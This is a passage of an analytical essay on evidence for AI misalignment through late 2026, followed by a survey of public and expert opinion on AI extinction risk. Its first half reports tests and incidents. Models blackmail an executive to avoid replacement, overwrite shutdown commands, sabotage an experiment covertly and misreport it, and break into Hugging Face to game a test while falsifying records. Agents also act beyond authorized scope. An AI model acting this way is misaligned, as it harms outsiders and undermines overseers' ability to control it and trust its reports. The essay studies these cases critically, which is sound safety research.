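A second version gave Alex no particular goal and described its replacement as a better system with the same priorities. In a third, Alex faced no threat but had a conflicting goal, and could leak military blueprints to a rival company that shared that goal. The table shows how often seven of the models did harm in 100 runs of each version.

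| Model | Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat | Blackmail, with a threat only | Leak, with a goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

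The models' harmful behavior varied with the scenario. GPT-4.1 almost never blackmailed Kyle when it had no conflicting goal, but it leaked the blueprints nearly every time it had one. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from one run of Llama 4 Maverick.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle less often when the researchers told it not to use personal affairs as leverage, but it still did so in 37% of runs. In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen to survive, and the model could cancel the emergency call. Nine of the ten models in the published results canceled it at least some of the time, although Anthropic called this setup extremely contrived.

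Salib (2025) wrote in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that worries about "rogue AI" had belonged mostly to science fiction until this study. But at the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) thought that people were reading too much into tests like these. They compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found through statistical analysis that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's famous 16-sign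 "sentence" was a jumbled, repeated demand for an orange, which an animal could produce by signing more or less at random until the food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming, such as relying on anecdotes. In a widely repeated story from 2023, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

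Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. It did, but this may show only that models follow instructions. Another study counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to hack the game, although a model might have just played badly. But Summerfield and colleagues accept part of the chess result, because OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games.

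Critics of these scenarios also think that frightening stories make ordinary behavior look sinister. In one test, models were ordered to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to. In other studies, a model is told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down. Critics argue that nobody would see a threat in a model that wavered between two desserts after equally contradictory orders. They also argue that a model playing a villain doesn't necessarily have a villain's goals, just as an actor who plays a gangster isn't likely to be violent.

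Some of this criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's study, which reported rates for many models and included control runs. Those runs are good evidence that threats and conflicting goals caused the misbehavior. But the study's 96% blackmail rate can't serve as an estimate for real use. Anthropic deliberately closed off options that an AI system would have in an ordinary office, such as complaining to somebody else, and it adjusted the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more.

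Such artificial tests can reasonably be defended. Engineers crash cars into walls to find out whether the seat belts hold, even though this doesn't measure how often drivers hit walls. Similarly, Anthropic's study showed that safety training could fail under pressure. The comparison with actors is also limited, because if a model plays a blackmailer while it controls a real email account, a real person receives the threat. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

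Some later work is more careful. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on new stories, published the transcripts and warned readers not to rank models by the results. In one story, an AI agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those 11 runs, it reported that the work had gone well and admitted the truth only when the project leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs. Many models interfered without permission but told the team.

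Lynch and colleagues were again searching for failures, so their results are not estimates of how often models sabotage real work. They also report that Anthropic has made substantial progress against blackmail in the original tests. Its newer models may be safer, or they may only have become better at handling one well-known kind of scenario.

### Tests that the model recognizes

To test whether recognizing an evaluation changes a model's behavior, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real situation. The model wrote that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of 500 runs and that the situation was real in 21.4%. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real, but in only 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

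This suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. But the researchers did not assign the two beliefs at random, so something else that varied between runs, such as how much attention the model paid to particular emails, could have made the model more likely both to call the situation real and to blackmail Kyle. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

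Recognizing a test could also make a model look more dangerous. A story with an affair, a deadline and an unreachable board resembles a thriller, and a model that has learned from thrillers might continue the plot. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that often sabotaged the experiment in secret, and it also wrote most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. But it sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so Lynch and colleagues could not tell whether recognizing the test made any difference.

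It is also hard to measure whether models recognize tests. Some researchers show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Summerfield and colleagues object that a good score on this task doesn't show that a model notices when it is being tested itself, just as a program can learn to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Until researchers know the direction of the bias for a particular model, they can't correct its results.

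### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran them as agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet.

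Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They worked out the secret codes that normally prove success, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never included a check on how the codes were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

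Hugging Face had earlier concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026). METR's account is more convincing because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. On either account the agents were trying to cheat, which fits the prediction that AI systems will exploit the literal wording of a goal. AI systems had cheated before, in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026).

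The evidence of deception is less clear. About 7% of the agent transcripts that METR examined contained falsified records of what the agents had done, though all the falsifications it found were small tests. When the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to fool the scoring program rather than people, but anyone who relied on the same records could have been misled.

More than 90% of the 533 agents METR counted as already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader wanted to honor an agent that had refused to take part by naming it. Another complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms,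 and called for the access and editorial independence that air-crash investigators have.

METR says its report notes any removal by OpenAI of material important to its conclusions. But the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to search the enormous transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover how training had produced the behavior or whether the agents under investigation would have done worse things in other circumstances. Answers to those questions would be especially useful for judging the scenarios. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to look for the root causes and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

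### Other incidents in 2026

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real systems during security tests. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the models had internet access by mistake. One attacked a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, and downloaded and deleted data. Another published a malicious program that real computers installed. These failures began with human mistakes, and the models were carrying out attacks that testers had asked for. Even so, most people would expect a human tester who came across a stranger's accounts to stop, and only one of the four models reportedly backed off after breaking in.

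The UK AI Security Institute had similar results in its tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that agents from both companies took unauthorized actions, and that an agent tried to trick a human into running malicious code. Of the 19 actions the institute recorded, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Calculating rates from those counts would require knowing how often each model had the opportunity to take such actions.

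In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The problem had persisted after the Hugging Face attack, but this time the company found it before releasing the model. This supports sceptics who expect people to notice dangers and intervene.

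On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that the behavior came from a safety measure, training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

Other cases arose outside security tests. Late in 2025, researchers working on Alibaba's ROME model noticed its agents trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission. This looks like a small example of gathering resources, though it doesn't show that the model's goal was power. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, after he rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. This is uncomfortably close to the blackmail scenario, and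 no researcher had removed the agent's other options, though it is only one case.

The total number of incidents is hard to interpret, partly because the published figures can't all measure the same thing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. That increase could reflect more agents in use or more people looking for incidents after the July attack. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A California lawsuit, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits.

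### Confirmation or carelessness

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, regards the July attack as an early example of the loss of control he has warned about. He said the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure as well as breaking into Hugging Face, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. One of the METR investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The case for this reading is that the agents had a harmless objective, passing a test, and treated other people's property as a means to it, which is also what makes the paperclip machine dangerous. Nobody told the agents to do this, and they continued after acknowledging that it was wrong.

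The other reading is that OpenAI ran a badly designed test without adequate security. OpenAI wrote that the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, and that its product safeguards would have detected the attack. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" but stressed that the test differed from normal use. Some of the tasks were impossible, some of the safeguards were off, and the agents found Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed on the internet.

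OpenAI's agents were already probing Hugging Face for weaknesses on May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The researcher who discovered this thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the probing at the time. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knew its safeguards were inadequate and continued testing, according to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026). OpenAI disputes the allegations as presented and says it has since added safeguards. It also objects to being singled out for risks the whole industry faces.

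Both readings can be true, since takeover stories such as *AI 2027* also depend on people missing warning signs. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If better security would have prevented the incident, that is a good reason to improve it, but it doesn't show that companies will do so while racing one another.

The incident also differs from the stories in important ways. The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score, not to rule people. They recorded their intentions in written reasoning that investigators could read. An AI patiently hiding a long-term goal would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack.

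How much the attack should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if the scenarios were wrong. Suppose a woman gives the scenarios a 10% chance of being broadly right, and thinks an incident like this would be 90% likely if they were. If she thinks it would be 60% likely even if they were wrong, because companies often test software carelessly, her estimate should rise from 10% to about 14%. If she thinks it would be only 10% likely if they were wrong, her estimate should rise to 50%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the same event can change two reasonable people's estimates by very different amounts.

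Knowing the stories can also lead people to suspect AI in failures where it played no part. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigators and the companies instead found a problem with a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity fault.

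The July attack also led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to predict in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His claim is about what such a swarm could do, so it wouldn't be refuted if no takeover happened in 2027. Tests of what the agents can do by then would be better evidence.

### A sceptic's checklist from 2025

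Shortly before these events, El Louadi made a similar check in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 30, 2025). He argued that the scenarios needed three things nobody had observed: sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that people could not fix. Like Gebru, he considered talk of extinction a distraction.

His claim about self-improvement has held up best. He meant a system that keeps redesigning itself without people choosing its goals and methods, and no one has publicly demonstrated one. But he saw no sign that AI was accelerating its own development. That is harder to maintain after METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI.

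Some of his supporting evidence was weak even in 2025. He pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending rose. Scores can't go above 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top. He also thought that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But for most of that time no machine could write a useful program, so the lack of self-improving machines is not very informative.

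"Strategic awareness" is harder to judge. The agents in the July attack showed it if it means planning around obstacles, dividing up work and taking account of how others will judge the result. If it means some form of consciousness, we can't tell from the attack whether they had it. El Louadi's description of AI models as lacking the properties that would make catastrophe plausible now looks too strong.

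Nobody is known to have died in any of the 2026 incidents, so lethal misalignment has not been observed. El Louadi classed ordinary alignment difficulties as observable and highly tractable, and he could put the July attack in that category. The progress against blackmail partly supports his view, but the covert sabotage found in newer models counts against it, since fixing one failure evidently didn't prevent others.

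The table below compares the six predictions with the evidence up to late November 2026. "In the world" includes incidents that began in a test but affected outsiders. For shutdown, "not seen" means none of the incidents above is a clear case.

| Predicted failure | In constructed tests | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the letter of a goal | Seen | Seen: agents attacked Hugging Face to help them cheat on a test |
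| Deceiving overseers | Seen: one model often sabotaged an experiment secretly | Partly seen: agents falsified records, apparently to fool a scoring program rather than people |
| Acting outside permitted limits | Seen | Seen in several incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| Resisting shutdown | Seen, often in stories that left few other options | Not seen |
| Seeking power | Seen only in limited forms, such as tampering with a chess game | Partly seen: agents took control of computers, apparently as a means to pass a test |
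| Self-improvement without humans | Not seen | Not seen: AI speeds up AI research, but people still direct it |

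## What the public believes, and what changes its mind

Americans' answers about AI and extinction vary so much between polls that almost anyone in this dispute can find a figure that supports their view. In October 2025, 53% of adults told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that only 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about human survival at 73% on September 30. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

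Several organizations ran polls within two weeks of the September warnings. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports one by Politico and the research firm Public First. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, which carries a Reuters report, cover two others. YouGov's *AI* (2026) has figures from the spring, before the warnings.

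| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 23–27, 2025; 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
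| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18, 2026; 2,051 adults | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to September 20, 2026; 1,277 adults | Whether AI is having a negative or positive impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
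| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026; adults nationwide | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026; adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high |

### Why the answers differ

Quinnipiac's question contains the word "could", so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly agree that AI could threaten human survival, and be concerned about it. Pollsters have been getting large majorities with similar wording for years. In July 2023, about three in four Democrats and Republicans alike said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that May, cited by Reason, 61% said AI could threaten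 the future of civilization. Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore poor evidence of new alarm. It mostly shows that people consider the danger possible, as many critics of the scenarios also do.

Concern also differs from probability because it depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A woman who gives her house a 1-in-500 chance of burning down this year may be concerned enough to buy a smoke alarm. A man who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity may say he isn't very concerned because he can't do anything about it. Others may take the question to mean how much they would mind extinction. YouGov's 45% is the share of people who said they were concerned, not an estimate of the risk, and many of them may think extinction unlikely. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a probability, their median answer was 2%.

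The answer options explain much of the gap between the Politico and ABC polls. Newspapers reported that 63% of Americans in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk, nearly twice the 33% who told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high. But 26 of those 63 points came from people who chose "moderate". The other 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, which is close to ABC's figure. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, so one person might use it for a 2% chance of extinction and another for a 30% chance.

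The gap between Yahoo's 53% and The Argument's 27% is harder to explain, since both polls asked what was likely. Sampling error is far too small to explain it. The Argument surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, and "destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct". Someone who thinks chatbots are ruining friendship and education might well say AI will destroy humanity without expecting anyone to die. A change of mood between October and June probably doesn't explain the gap, because other polls show Americans becoming more negative about AI in that period.

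Many people also seem to answer these questions without having thought much about them. In the Yahoo poll, 61% said it was likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central (2025). SmarterArticles reports that 63% in the same poll thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both outcomes likely. Many respondents probably judged each statement separately and agreed that it sounded plausible, although the two answers can be consistent. A machine doesn't have to be cleverer than people to escape their control, and a person could also consider each outcome "somewhat likely" at 50%.

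The other items in a poll also matter. ABC's respondents rated extinction alongside more familiar dangers, and 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Extinction ranked last among the risks reported. When YouGov asked about possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, at least four causes worried more people than AI did. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55% of respondents that August named nuclear war when they could pick up to three of the most likely causes.

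Another YouGov result resembles the conjunction fallacy. When YouGov asked how concerned people were that any technology would end the human race, 41% were very or somewhat concerned. AI is a technology, so this share should be at least as large as the share concerned about AI alone, which was 45% in April 2026. The surveys used different samples, so the difference could be chance, though one would still expect the broader question to draw more concern.

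### What moved after September

Researchers have to repeat the same question to find out whether people have changed their minds, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare. Among the best available is YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI could end the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and MarketingProfs reports that it fell to 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov noted that it rose during 2025, and it reached 45% in April 2026.

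Public concern therefore ended up almost exactly where it had started. Over roughly the same three years, METR's time horizon for the best AI models grew from about 4 minutes to about 12 hours, a factor of 180, so public concern does not respond steadily to what the models can do. Publicity may be part of the explanation, since the first poll came just after the Future of Life Institute's open letter and a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Question order may also have had some effect. In 2023 the extinction question was the third of three, but in 2026 it followed a long series about AI, including a list of possible harms such as deepfakes and surveillance.

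The April 2026 survey came five months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how his warning affected people. SmarterArticles claims the warning had a clear effect, citing Politico's 63% as evidence that belief "rose on cue". But its earlier figure, Yahoo's 53%, came from a different question with different answers. Comparing Politico's 63% with ABC's 33% in the same way would suggest that belief had nearly halved by October.

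Some pollsters did repeat more general questions. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and at the end of September it found that 53% did. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference between two polls about 4, so the rise could be chance.

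In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If hearing such warnings quickly turned people against AI, these general measures should have changed more. A change in beliefs about extinction might not have shown up in them, though, because someone can become more afraid for humanity's survival and still find AI useful at work.

The slower changes before September were larger. On Quinnipiac's question about daily life, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Publication dates can make such changes look more sudden than they were. When Chapman University published its annual survey of American fears in October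 2026, the top ten included two fears about AI for the first time, that it would harm the political process and that it would hurt the economy. But the university had collected the data in the spring, as Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) points out.

Support for slowing AI development also predates the September warnings. In the 2023 poll reported by Axios, 72% preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. In September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be good and 13% that it would be bad. The questions differ too much to show that support declined, but the results don't suggest that the warnings created it either.

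Political loyalty may be starting to affect people's answers. Trump called the warnings a hoax. In Politico's poll, taken from September 13 to 15, 17% of both Trump's and Harris's 2024 voters considered the destruction of humanity almost certain. Including those who saw a significant risk, the totals were 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters. In ABC's October poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was 9 points in the first poll and 16 in the second, as one would expect if Republicans were being influenced by the president. But the two polls used different questions and defined the political groups differently, so testing this also requires asking the same question again over time.

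### How experts compare

Katja Grace, whose objections to the takeover argument appeared earlier, also led one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It collected responses in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

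Some of the researchers answered a version of the question that named humans' inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so this figure should have been the lower of the two. People who publish research on AI evidently make the same mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's students made about the flood and the earthquake.

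Experts can also be both hopeful and worried. About two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. A poll with only a question about optimism would not have recorded this worry.

When both groups are asked for a probability, the public is not obviously more alarmed than the experts. The median was 2% for the Forecasting Research Institute's college graduates, 3% for the AI experts in its 2022 tournament and 5% in Grace's survey. The questions weren't identical, though, and college graduates aren't a sample of the whole public. The public's 45% and 73% are shares of people, while the experts' 5% is the probability a typical respondent gave, so comparing them doesn't show that ordinary people think the danger is many times greater.

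Experts and the public differ much more over the benefits. In a survey the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. People who expect great benefits are more likely to choose a career in AI, so some of this gap probably existed before the experts studied the technology.

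Among the public, greater familiarity with AI goes with more worry in one survey and less in another. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% overall. But according to Marketplace, Chapman's survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Both could be true, because using a chatbot every day and reading about AI safety are different kinds of familiarity. Neither result shows whether the familiarity or the worry came first, since worry may lead people to read about AI and may also put them off using it.

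### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Many critics of extinction scenarios claim that the stories draw the public's attention away from harms AI already causes. Gebru and El Louadi have both argued this. SmarterArticles quotes Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who in September 2026 called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. Nordmann's complaint that people waste scarce ethical concern on implausible futures rests on the same idea, that more worry about one danger means less about another.

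Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, such as discrimination or misinformation, or described its benefits.

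The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction. Because the researchers assigned the headlines at random, this is good evidence that the headlines caused the change, and much stronger evidence than any comparison between polls.

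The result is strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers from worrying about AI's other risks. ABC's poll is consistent with that result. A month after extinction had dominated the news about AI, respondents were still far more likely to see a high risk of hacking or lost jobs than of extinction.

But a person can easily take on another worry, while a legislature has limited time for hearings and a newspaper has a limited number of reporters. Warnings about extinction could push discrimination off a committee's agenda even if voters cared about discrimination as much as before. An experiment on readers can't test this. Testing it would require comparing how committees, newsrooms and research funders divided their time and money before and after a wave of warnings. The experiments also measured people's reactions to only a few headlines, and months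 of coverage might affect them differently.

### What persuades people, and to do what

Hearing the case at length doesn't necessarily change people's minds. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, 54 of the 89 people who answered both times gave the same estimate after Soares's talk as before, although they had chosen to come. The study had no control group, so it provides much weaker evidence that a message can change opinions than Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do.

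Soares may need people to act as well as believe him, and warnings of extinction appear to be a poor way to get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with just over 1,000 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death and see no obvious link between extinction and their own lives. It recommends that campaigners talk about everyday harms, which could create political demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

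This is advice about tactics, so it doesn't settle whether the extinction argument is sound. Warnings about a pension shortfall probably persuade fewer 25-year-olds than warnings about rent, even when the shortfall is real. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about jobs because that message tests better is also hiding the real reason for the campaign, and people who discover this may trust the next warning less.

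The Argument's poll suggests why campaigners look for other messages. Although 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two.

SmarterArticles finds the same gap in how people behave. In February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London in a protest held by PauseAI and Pull the Plug. PauseAI described it as the largest protest ever organized specifically around AI safety. Meanwhile, 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll found chatbots helpful. SmarterArticles also points out that Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries didn't include AI among its 16 topics, but this is weaker evidence because respondents couldn't choose a topic that wasn't listed.

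One explanation is that these aren't firm beliefs. Saying "likely" to a pollster takes little effort, and a person who had never considered the question may soon forget the answer. Another is that people mean what they say but feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, which includes the interview, also reports that few Americans think either major party would handle AI better. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has little reason to vote on it, however frightening it seems. Many people may also expect the danger to come long after the next election.

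Pollsters could tell some of these explanations apart by asking the same people again a month later, or by asking whether they would give something up. Quinnipiac's respondents overwhelmingly supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but most would hardly notice the slowdown. Asking whether they would pay higher taxes for inspections would be a harder test.

### Fiction and industry warnings

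People who think the scenarios mislead often say that films and company executives have primed the public to fear AI. Some evidence supports them. Theusch brought up *Terminator* without any prompting that the report mentions, and said that people relate to it. Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about catastrophe raise concern, so the executives' warnings presumably can too. About half of the respondents to Politico's poll believed the executives were sincere, and 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

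People can believe a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts an executive might discount the executive's warning, or might become more frightened because that executive is in charge of the technology.

Films can't easily explain why concern fell between 2023 and 2024 and then rose again, since they were available throughout. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. One would expect the reverse order if *Terminator* had formed most people's opinions. Fiction probably gives people a ready picture of the danger when a pollster asks about it, but we can't tell from the polls how much of the concern would remain without it.

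### Does the public see what experts discount?

The polls don't show that ordinary people recognize a danger to which specialists have become accustomed, though some defenders of the scenarios could read them that way. When people give probabilities, theirs are no higher than the experts', and their other answers aren't consistent enough to suggest a considered view of how AI might escape control. The defenders would have some grounds for distrusting an industry's experts, since there are precedents for doing so and people who build a technology have reasons to play down its risks.

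The YouGov survey from April 2026 is especially hard to reconcile with this idea. It asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, both today and in ten years. On average, the share who thought AI would be better than professionals in a decade was only four points higher than the share who thought it was better already. For creating software, the share rose from 34% to 37%, and for scientific research from 26% to 28%. For translation, it fell from 47% to 45%. The largest rise, for diagnosing medical conditions, was nine points.

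The public therefore expects ten more years of AI development to change rather little. That is closer to a forecast that progress will stall than to anything in *AI 2027*. Yet in the same survey, 54% said AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so. Many respondents seem to believe in a general way that machines will overtake people, without applying that belief to any particular job.

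### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

These answers give more support to people who argue from trends, who say intuition is bad at following exponential growth. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed this in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). They gave people a series of rapidly rising numbers and asked them to continue it. Participants' estimates were often less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

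By Anthropic's figures, the longest time horizon for AI rose from an hour and a half in March 2025 to 12 hours a year later. Somebody who makes the mistake of expecting the same gain of ten and a half hours again will predict 22.5 hours for March 2027. Somebody who expects the same eightfold growth will predict 96 hours. The first forecast is less than a quarter of the second after only one year, and the gap would keep widening.

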